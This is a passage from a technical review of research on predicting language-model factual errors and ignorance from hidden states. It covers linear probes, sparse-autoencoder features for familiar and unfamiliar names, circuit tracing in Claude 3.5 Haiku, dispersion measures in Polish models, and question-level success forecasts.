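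The controls don't cover the question's topic or wording, which can matter a great deal. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) predicted the errors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using a 22.7-million-parameter text encoder that was given only the question. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the encoder's AUROC was 0.826, and a probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.888. When the training and test questions covered different topics, the encoder fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703. So the question alone was enough to achieve most of the probe's original score, but the probe's lead over the encoder grew from 0.06 to 0.13 once topic no longer helped.

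The Arabic Wikipedia facts cover 13 topic areas, and the models have presumably stored a larger share of the facts in some areas than in others, so some of the 0.953 probably reflects topic. Measuring how much would require a text-only baseline on the same 5,000 facts.

### From unknown facts to wrong answers

The probes predict whether a fact is labeled "unknown", not whether a particular answer will be wrong, but the two nearly coincide on these facts. An answer picked at random from the eight for a fact is wrong 98.9 to 99.7% of the time if the fact is unknown, depending on the model, and at most 25% of the time if it is known.

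In the worst case for Llama, the AUROC for predicting errors on the 5,000 facts would still be about 0.86. This case assumes that Llama answers every known fact correctly only six times out of eight, and that the probe can't separate the wrong answers to those facts from the right ones. Four-fifths of the wrong answers would then come from unknown facts, so the AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.953 + 0.2 × 0.5. If Llama nearly always answers known facts correctly, the AUROC is close to 0.95.

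As with the detector in the worked example, the odds alone could explain all of this. The test can't show whether the probe would detect a lucky guess, because the model made none on the unknown facts in the test set.

Leaving out the weak facts made the task easier. They make up 3 to 4% of the set for Gemma-4-31B but roughly 10% for gpt-oss, for which about 15% of the facts in Arabic are labeled known. They are also hard to label consistently. When Aijaz and colleagues drew eight new answers from Gemma-4-12B for each of about 5,000 facts, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak labels did.

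Results on balanced classes also don't show how a probe would perform on the full set, where known facts are rare. For Gemma-4-31B, 129 of every 1,000 Arabic facts are known and 831 are unknown. Suppose its probe flags 80% of the unknown facts and wrongly flags 20% of the known ones, which is about what an AUROC of 0.89 allows. It would flag 665 unknown facts and 26 known ones, so 96% of its warnings would be correct. It would also clear 166 unknown facts and 103 known ones, so even leaving the weak facts aside, the model would answer most of the cleared questions wrongly.

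The grading also introduced errors. A program marked an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or a listed variant of it. Arabic names can have several English spellings, and adding variants in a pilot raised the number of English facts counted as known from 6 to 30 out of 200. To check the final version, the researchers had other models re-mark 1,080 items for each of four of the five models. The estimated grading error rate was 4.6% for Llama, 5.8% for Gemma-4-12B, 10.8% for Qwen and 13.4% for gpt-oss.

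Most of these errors were right answers that the grading program had rejected. For Gemma-4-12B they made up 4.5% of the whole set, which is large compared with the 6.5% of facts the model knows in Arabic and the 10.0% it knows in English. If the rejected answers cluster on certain kinds of question, such as those about names with many spellings, a probe could partly be learning which questions the program misgrades.

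### When the model says it doesn't know

A model can also fail to answer correctly without stating anything false, by saying "I don't know". The grader never counted this reply as correct, so facts that always received it were labeled "unknown". The table shows the probe scores and the share of unknown facts for which the models gave such a reply at least once in eight tries.

| Model | "I don't know", Arabic | "I don't know", English | Best probe AUROC |
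|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 5.0% | 0.953 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5% | 0.1% | 0.923 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% | Not tested |

Llama was ten times as likely to reply this way to questions about the same facts in Arabic as in English. A user therefore can't rely on the model's admissions, because they depend heavily on the language of the question.

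The admissions also make the probe result for Llama harder to interpret. The hidden state just before the answer may well contain signs that the model is about to write "I don't know", and a probe that detected them would be predicting a refusal rather than a false statement. This can't be the main explanation for the Gemma results, because those models almost never gave such replies in English and rarely did in Arabic.

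### Checking with a single answer

Labelling the full set with eight answers per question took about 39 hours for Gemma-4-12B on a machine with eight H100 processors, while running the probe takes less than an hour. Aijaz and colleagues therefore also tested how well a single answer predicts the full label. Calling a fact unknown whenever one randomly chosen answer was wrong agreed with the full label 91 to 97% of the time. Calling every fact unknown would have agreed 71 to 88% of the time.

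This works well for labelling a dataset, but marking the sample requires knowing the right answer. The same is true of a simulation in which Gemma-4-12B answered an Arabic question only if a separate first sample had been right. Wrong answers fell from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%, while right answers fell only from 8.5% to 6.9%. This check would not be useful on a live question, because it requires already knowing the answer. The probe also needs marked answers for training, but it can then score new questions without them.

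### Missing, or only out of reach?

Aijaz and colleagues argue that the models have not stored the unknown facts, rather than that they store them but have trouble retrieving them. Their main evidence is that the models gave no right answers in eight samples for 91 to 98% of the facts labelled unknown. But a fact is labelled unknown only if the model gets it right at most once in eight samples, so the figure only shows how many of these facts had no right answers rather than one. Eight failures are also weak evidence that an answer is not stored, because *Inside-Out* found signs of stored answers after a thousand failures.

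They also argue that the probe identifies these facts as unknown from the hidden states. But they trained it on whether the model answers correctly, so a stored answer that the model can't retrieve gets the same label as a missing one. Calderon and colleagues found many such cases in the strongest models, especially among rare facts.

The labels also rest on one way of asking in each language. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues found that tiny changes to a prompt that preserved its meaning considerably changed which knowledge gaps a method detected. Most of the unknown facts are probably missing from an 8-billion-parameter model, since models of that size store much less than larger ones. This is less certain for gpt-oss. Aijaz and colleagues note that whether a fact is missing or stored but not recalled matters little in practice, because the model doesn't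 give the answer either way.

### The same facts are unknown to different models

Models from different families largely lack the same facts. Aijaz and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of facts in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one. For pairs of these models, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts but only 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones.

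Large sets overlap substantially by chance, though. If two models each fail on 90% of the facts independently, their unknown sets will overlap by 0.81/0.99, or 0.82, and their known sets by only 0.01/0.19, or 0.05. In Arabic, the measured overlaps were 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level for unknown facts and 5 to 12 times for known ones, so the overlap in known facts is stronger relative to chance. The unknown sets overlap mainly because nearly every model fails on nearly all the facts.

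A list of facts unknown to one model correctly identified the facts unknown to another 76 to 99% of the time, 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that all the facts were unknown to the second model. Within the Gemma family, 98% of the facts unknown to the 31-billion-parameter model were also unknown to the smaller model. Some of the overlap may come from flaws in the shared questions, since a badly worded question or a wrong reference answer would count against every model.

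*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a related pattern on general benchmarks. Pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often.

When models lack the same facts, a successful probe is harder to interpret. Ashuach and colleagues found that their probes predicted a model's errors about as well from another model's hidden states as from its own, and they suggest that agreement between models is the reason. Aijaz and colleagues did not run that comparison, so their probes may be detecting only which questions are obscure for models in general. This hardly matters for a practical warning system, because the warning would be correct either way.

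### Longer reasoning on unknown facts

Turning on reasoning in Gemma-4-12B raised the share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. More than three-quarters of the facts remained unknown in both languages. The researchers also compared three reasoning-effort settings in gpt-oss on about 150,000 facts.

| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Known, Arabic | Known, English |
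|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

Twenty times as much reasoning added 4.6 percentage points in Arabic and 1.7 in English. The results for high effort are probably too favourable, because the model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning in nearly half the samples, and the researchers excluded questions with too few usable answers.

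The models also tended to reason longer about unknown facts, where reasoning helped least. In Arabic, Gemma-4-12B used an average of 1,062 tokens for unknown facts and 561 for known ones, and gpt-oss used 412 and 210. Qwen showed no such difference. Unusually long reasoning on a simple factual question may therefore be a sign that the model doesn't know the answer, and it can be measured without access to hidden states. However, these averages don't show how reliable the sign would be for a single question.

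At least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens generated for unknown facts came before a wrong answer. This is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because the labels for the reasoning models depend on answers given after reasoning, so any fact that reasoning reliably recovered would not be in the unknown group. Comparing Gemma with and without reasoning is a fairer test, and it showed a small gain from reasoning.

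*Thinking to Recall* reports more favourable results for reasoning. On one benchmark, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once in up to 100 samples. Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from the measure, because Aijaz and colleagues would not count a fact as "known" after one success in a hundred. The studies also tested different facts, and reasoning can help only when the model has stored the answer or can work it out. More text was not always better in *Thinking to Recall* either. On the same benchmark, replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with meaningless filler text helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which the benefit declined.

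### Why did the larger models score lower?

The probe's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.923 to 0.890 as the models grew from 8 to 12 to 31 billion parameters. With 5,000 facts per model, these gaps are too large to be sampling noise. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that a larger model's knowledge may be harder for a linear probe to read. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and only two of them are from the same family.

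Other studies found stronger signals in larger models. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, also used hidden states from before the answer, and found the strongest signal in the largest of their six models, at 70 billion parameters. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in 20 models. The gap between the AUROC and a perfect score shrank with model size in all five families, and by about 21% per doubling in Gemma-4. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes that judged supplied answers did slightly better on larger models of the same family. The last two results don't contradict the falling scores, because judging a statement is a different task from predicting ignorance, but they are evidence against the idea that hidden states generally become harder to read as models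 grow.

A simpler explanation is that the test is harder with the larger model. Gemma-4-31B has stored about twice as many of the Arabic facts as Gemma-4-12B, and the additional ones are presumably more obscure and more like the facts it hasn't stored. The probe would then have to separate two more similar groups. Llama's frequent "I don't know" replies in Arabic may also have raised its score. Testing both Gemma models on the same facts, half stored by both and half by neither, would help separate the effect of size from the effect of which facts each model has stored.

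## Internal features that register familiar and unfamiliar names

Aijaz and colleagues' probes detected a signal of missing knowledge, but they could not show whether the model uses it. In 2025, two teams looked for the signal itself and then altered it to see how the model's answers changed. Both found internal features for familiar and unfamiliar names that affect whether a model answers or declines.

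### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a hidden state rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Models seem to represent more concepts than a hidden state has numbers, so they spread each concept over many numbers that other concepts also use.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few more meaningful parts. It turns the hidden state x into a longer list a, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

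a = f(x·W₁ + b₁)

x̂ = a·W₂ + b₂

The function f sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in a)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises using many entries, so nearly all the entries are zero for any given token.

Each entry of a is a feature, which is active on a token if the entry is above zero. Each feature has a direction d, the vector it contributes to the rebuilt hidden state. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should represent, so researchers work it out from the text on which each one is active. They can also turn a feature up while the model runs, a form of steering, by replacing x with x + αd, where α sets the strength.

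Unlike a probe, an autoencoder trains without labels. Labels matter only afterwards, when researchers use them to choose a feature.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched existing autoencoders for features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

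The researchers took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the public database Wikidata. They had the models complete sentences about each name's attributes, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They classed a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess or a failure of recall could put a name in the wrong group.

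They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. For detecting unknown names, each feature received the separation score

s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

and for detecting known names, the same difference with the sign reversed. A feature that is active on every unknown name and no known one scores 1. In the smaller Gemma model, the best scores rose up to about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

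To find features that work for any type of name, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. They excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The top known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the top unknown-name feature is active on slightly altered versions of these names, "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often, as expected.

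### Turning the features up and down

A feature might separate the two groups of names without affecting the model's answers. To test for an effect, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat versions of the models, which Google had trained to decline some questions instead of guessing. They asked 100 questions about unknown names and counted the refusals.

In the 2-billion-parameter model, turning up the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types of name. It could also make the model refuse questions about famous people. The unaltered model correctly gave LeBron James's birthplace as Akron, Ohio, but with the feature turned up it replied that it couldn't provide such personal details.

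Turning up the known-name feature had a much weaker effect. In one example, the model normally declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but with the feature turned up it described him as a baseball player born on August 1, 1994. Across the test, however, refusals fell only slightly, and in Llama they didn't fall at all. So the evidence that these features can cause refusals is stronger than the evidence that they can cause invented answers.

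The added vector was also about twice as long as the hidden state. An intervention that large could disrupt a model in many ways, so the researchers tested ten random features at the same strength for comparison. They also did the reverse, changing the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply.

Adding the direction produces refusals and removing it prevents many of them, so the direction is a cause of refusal in this model. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama. The Gemma autoencoders were trained on the base models, before any chat training, which suggests that chat training linked refusal to a signal that was already there.

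The features also affect recall. The attention heads that extract attributes from a name attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues changed this pattern by steering with the features, and compared each feature's average effect on attention with the effects of ten random features. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons were statistically significant in the expected direction.

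| Model | Known-name feature raises attention | Unknown-name feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The second-best unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 9B did better, with 9 of 10. If an unknown-name signal reduces attention to the name, it might also make a stored fact harder to retrieve when the model wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar. The experiment did not test for this.

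Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts errors directly. They used an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, left out the questions it refused to answer, and compared feature activations just before right and wrong answers. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active on passages about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its score is well below those of Aijaz and colleagues' probes, but it is a single feature, and the two studies used different models and questions.

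### How a familiar name can lead to a wrong answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made up of 30 million features, and traced how the active features affected one another and the next token. Because the substitute only approximates the model, they checked its predictions by changing the corresponding features in Haiku itself.

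Michael Batkin is a made-up name. Outside the chat format, Haiku completed the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat what sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of such a person.

In the chat, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so it appears to be on by default for any question. A second group, the "unknown name" features, strengthens the first and also seems to be on by default whenever a name appears. Haiku can answer a question about Michael Jordan because features linked to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress both groups.

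Interventions supported this account. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified". Turning the features up lets the model answer but doesn't supply the missing fact, so the model guesses.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The circuit suggests the following sequence:

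1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features, as it does for any question.
2. Karpathy's name is familiar, so several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan example become active, though more weakly than they were for Jordan.
3. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and Haiku starts to answer.
4. Haiku then has to produce a title, and it links Karpathy with deep learning, so a well-known deep learning paper is a plausible guess.

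When Lindsey and colleagues turned the "known answer" features down far enough, the "can't answer" features recovered and Haiku declined to answer. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the paper's authors, none of the "known answer" features was active and Haiku declined without intervention.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says such errors occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example doesn't quite fit, because Haiku had evidently stored his field and used it to guess. Haiku either hadn't stored the title of one of his papers or failed to recall it. The trace can't show which, so Haiku may have made the error despite having stored a correct answer.

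The "known answer" features activated less strongly for Karpathy than for Jordan, so a detector might catch some of these errors by measuring how strongly those features activate. One example isn't enough to tell how often that would work.

The circuit is also incomplete. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. The examples therefore show that the mechanism exists in Haiku, but they don't show how many of Haiku's errors it explains.

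### Famous, obscure and invented names

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using four Polish language models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. It covers athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure but real and 42 invented names of each type. Each prompt asked for a one-sentence answer about who or what the name referred to.

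Brzezinka's main measure needs no autoencoder. It captures how widely activity spreads over the neurons of one MLP layer at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

and the inverse participation ratio is

IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

The IPR is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity, and 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 if four neurons are equally active and the rest are inactive, so 1/IPR can be read as the effective number of active neurons. Brzezinka also computed the entropy of the shares, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is higher when activity is more widely spread. Extreme activations can dominate both measures, so he capped the top 1% before computing them.

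The table gives the results for athletes, using the better of the two measures at the best layer. The token-count column is the surface baseline, which uses only the number of tokens in the name. The last column shows how many of the 42 famous athletes the model described correctly in all five sampled answers, first under strict and then under lenient marking.

| Model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Token count, famous vs invented | Famous athletes always right (strict / lenient) |
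|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0.681 | 0 / 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 0.681 | 2 / 16 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.612 | 10 / 24 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 0.612 | 19 / 33 |

Across all four types of name, the two measures separated famous from invented names with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, and a linear probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. For writers and musicians, token count did no better than chance, so name length can't explain the results.

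Invented names might also have unusual spellings that affect a model regardless of what it knows. Comparing famous athletes with obscure ones avoids this problem because all the names are real, and the separation was about as good. Spelling may still matter a little, because the larger models' activity also differed between obscure and invented names, and they should recognise neither.

Choosing the best layer and measure inflates the scores. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the selection, the 95th percentile of the resulting AUROCs was still 0.70 to 0.72. The main result is well above this range, and selecting on half the names and testing on the other half gave 0.93 to 0.97. Computing the IPR takes no training, but a user still needs some labelled examples to choose the layer and measure, and to know whether high or low values indicate an unfamiliar name.

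Token count is also a weak baseline. The groups differ in fame by design, so a simple popularity measure such as Wikipedia page views would probably separate them almost perfectly too. Running the same names through two Gemma-4 models, which are less specialised in Polish, gives better evidence that the signal depends on the model. Famous cities and writers remained easy to separate from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00, but the scores for athletes and musicians fell to between 0.66 and 0.87. The names were the same, and many of the famous athletes and musicians are known mainly in Poland, so the drop probably reflects what Gemma-4 had learned about them.

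Probes trained on one type of name mostly worked on the others, with average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. The worst results involved cities, where the Polish question began with "what is" instead of "who is". When Brzezinka used the same wording for cities and writers, a probe trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities in every model, but a probe trained on cities still scored only 0.82 to 0.98 on writers. A detector can therefore lose accuracy just because users phrase their questions differently from its training examples.

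### A signal that doesn't stop the answer

This signal hardly ever led the Bielik models to refuse or hedge. Of 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged, although two-thirds of the questions were about obscure or invented people. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but it didn't prevent them in the larger Gemma-4 model. Given the same prompts, that model refused in all five samples for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones, but for only 7 of the famous ones. Whether a familiarity signal leads to refusals seems to depend on how developers train the model.

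Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined why an internal signal may fail to stop a model from answering. They tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that either have no definite answer or come with text that lacks the necessary information. Wrong answers to these questions are not quite ignorance errors, because stored knowledge would not settle many of the questions.

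Before each answer, the researchers took the highest raw score of any token that would start an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest raw score of any token that would start an admission of ignorance. This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the difference to a small set of attention heads and MLP layers, typically about 5% of the total. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining tend to act later, often too weakly to change the outcome. Amplifying the components that promote abstaining by up to a thousandfold barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer.

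This contrasts with the near-total refusal that Ferrando and colleagues produced by adding a single direction. But amplifying a component only scales up what it already computes, while steering adds a chosen vector regardless of what the model computes. A small classifier trained on the components' activity was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own scores at deciding whether to answer or abstain. So the components contain some useful information that doesn't reach the output.

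### Recognising a subject is not the same as having the fact

A detector that flagged every question about an unfamiliar name, and no others, would miss every error about the 42 famous athletes in the Bielik study. Under the lenient marking, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave at least one wrong answer in five for 36 of these athletes, and the 11-billion-parameter model did so for 9.

This limit comes partly from what a familiarity signal describes. In Ferrando and colleagues' dataset, a film has six attributes, including its director, release date and running time. A film counts as known if the model gets two of them right, even if it gets the other four wrong. A feature chosen to match that label can't be expected to show which attributes the model gets wrong.

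The position of the hidden state is a second limit. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so a hidden state can't depend on later words. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the features at the end of the title would have the same values if the sentence continued with "was released in" instead. Like Gottesman and Geva's probe, they therefore give a single score for the subject rather than a score for each fact about it.

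Measuring at the end of the prompt removes the second limit, and Brzezinka tested whether the signal there could separate right from wrong answers about famous athletes. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the better dispersion measure scored between 0.68 and 0.78. The linear probe scored between 0.58 and 0.93, but it still scored 0.67 to 0.82 with shuffled labels. Its highest score, for the largest model, is based on only nine athletes with errors. Brzezinka reasonably treats that score as suggestive and the overall result as mostly negative.

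He also compares dispersion with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. At 11 billion parameters, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.872, and he concludes that it works where dispersion fails. But that figure is for all the athletes, while the disappointing results for dispersion are for only the famous ones.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Under strict marking, 23 of the famous athletes count as errors, and we can assume that all 84 obscure and invented ones do too. A signal that separates unfamiliar from famous names with an AUROC of 0.97, but can't tell right from wrong among the famous, would score

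(84 × 0.97 + 23 × 0.5) / 107 ≈ 0.87

Familiarity alone could therefore match semantic entropy on this test. A fair comparison would score both on the famous athletes only.

The Bielik prompts may also make errors about famous people unusually hard to predict. "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" lets the model choose which facts to include. It may correctly identify him as a footballer and then add a championship he never won. The hidden state before the answer begins may not yet determine whether that detail will appear. A question about his birthplace would fix the required fact, and a signal at the end of the question could reflect whether the model can supply it. Even then, errors about familiar subjects may be hard to catch, since a model that Cheang and colleagues trained to refuse on unassociated errors refused only 28% of the time on associated ones.

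## Predicting success from the question alone

A probe at the last token of a question can score each question separately, unlike a familiarity signal at the end of a name. The probe for obscure Arabic facts worked this way, but it only had to distinguish facts that a model usually gets right from facts that it never gets right. Trivia, birth years and math word problems are a harder test.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of forecast in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled 30 answers per question from Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters and graded each answer. They then trained the models to predict, at the question's last token, the probability of answering correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know".

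P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. The largest model gave 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, but 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) still helped to separate the maths, coding and story-completion questions that a model could answer from those it couldn't, but the probabilities no longer matched the actual success rates. Kadavath and colleagues retrained the models to make these forecasts, so their results don't show whether the information was easy to read in the hidden states before retraining.

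### One direction for right and wrong

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues left the models unchanged and used one of the simplest possible probes. They ran each model on questions from TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia, and saved the hidden state at the last token of each question. They then let the model answer, marked the answers, and averaged the hidden states separately for the questions it got right and the questions it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction,

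w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

and a new question with hidden state h gets the score

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and |w| is the length of w. A high score means that the model is likely to answer correctly.

For an invented example with only two numbers per hidden state, suppose the averages are (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with the hidden state (2, −1) scores

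((2 − 2.5) × 3 + (−1 − 1) × 4) / 5 = −1.9

The two averages score 2.5 and −2.5. This question's score of −1.9 is closer to −2.5, so the model will probably get it wrong. A question with the hidden state (6, −4) also scores −1.9, because differences at right angles to w don't affect the score.

The method needs little data. About 160 marked questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 gave one as good as all 48,540.

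### How well does the direction transfer?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They learned the direction from TriviaQA alone, then applied it to five other sets of questions. The table gives the range and mean of the probe's AUROC over the six models, and the mean for two baselines. The question-text baseline is a linear classifier trained on the same marked TriviaQA answers, using embeddings of the questions from OpenAI's text-embedding model. For the stated-confidence baseline, the researchers asked each model to give its confidence as a percentage.

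| Test questions | Example | Probe, range | Probe, mean | Question text, mean | Stated confidence, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Collective name of the four Hindu holy books | 0.73–0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Notable people | Thabo Mbeki's year of birth | 0.68–0.83 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | The country Hungerford is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Plain arithmetic | 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
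| Olympic medals | Winner of the men's team gymnastics in 1948 | 0.59–0.77 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | A word problem about selling clips over two months | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the question text predicted success better on average than the hidden states did. A more flexible text classifier, built from decision trees, reached 0.83 to 0.90 and beat the probe for all six models. The probe did better only on new topics, where the text classifiers lost much more accuracy than it did. Even there, stated confidence predicted the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's success at plain arithmetic better than the probe did (0.913 against 0.835), and the question text beat the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals.

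Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own ability that the text of the question lacks. The transfer results support this, but the comparison with the text classifiers is uneven. The probe uses only the difference between two averages, so it can't fit many quirks of TriviaQA, while the text classifiers fit thousands of weights or many decision trees. Applying the averaging method to the text embeddings would have been a fairer test. Predicting the model's success from a second model's hidden states would have been better still, since those contain the information any language model would extract from the question.

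The ranking also transferred better than any fixed cut-off. For Ministral 8B, the TriviaQA direction had an AUROC of 0.840 on cities. But with a cut-off chosen on TriviaQA, it classified only 50.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for a direction and cut-off learned on cities. A developer who uses such a probe on new kinds of questions would need some labelled examples to reset the cut-off, which is consistent with the poor calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found on new tasks.

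### Where "I don't know" falls

Some of the models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions scored lower along the direction than questions the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction also measures confidence.

Part of this pattern may come from the training labels, which counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Any such replies on TriviaQA therefore contributed to the average for wrong answers. The link is still informative on the other datasets, which were not used in training.

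Individual cases from Mistral 7B suggest that the score also depends on fame. Of the people whose birth year the model got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and the actor Jim Carter scored among the lowest. A. A. Milne, whose birth year it gave as 1892 instead of 1882, scored among the highest of those it got wrong. The probe can therefore miss errors about familiar people, as the familiarity features do.

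### Failure and success in mathematics

The TriviaQA direction did little better than guessing on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that models may represent success at factual recall and success at reasoning along different directions.

In the invented example, the trivia probe would fail if the hidden states for solved and unsolved word problems differed on average by (4, −3), which is at right angles to the trivia direction w. Both groups would then have the same average score on w, even though another probe could separate them. The researchers found that the directions they learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at nearly right angles to one another, except those for cities and notable people.

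A probe trained on GSM8K did better, with accuracies of 65 to 67%. So the hidden states contain some information about success on word problems, and probes trained on trivia failed mainly because what they had learned did not transfer.

GSM8K was also an unusual test because the prompt required a number straight away and its three examples showed no working. The models had to solve multi-step problems without writing down any steps, and they got only 10.7 to 44.3% right. The trivia direction predicted success well on plain arithmetic, so it did not fail on mathematics in general. The arithmetic questions range from "5 plus 2" to "531 times 955", so their difficulty may be easy to recognise, but it remains unclear why a direction learned from trivia should capture it.

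Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted success in mathematics before the model wrote anything. They let the models write out their reasoning when answering, and they trained a separate linear probe for each model on graded problems of the same kind as the test problems. They tried probes at every layer, reading the tokens that the chat format adds after the question, such as the marker that opens the model's turn. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the words of the problem and on its length.

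The table gives AUROCs averaged over three sets of maths problems. For GPT-OSS-20B, an answer is the majority vote of five samples, and the effort setting controls how long the model reasons.

| Model | Problems solved | Hidden states | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
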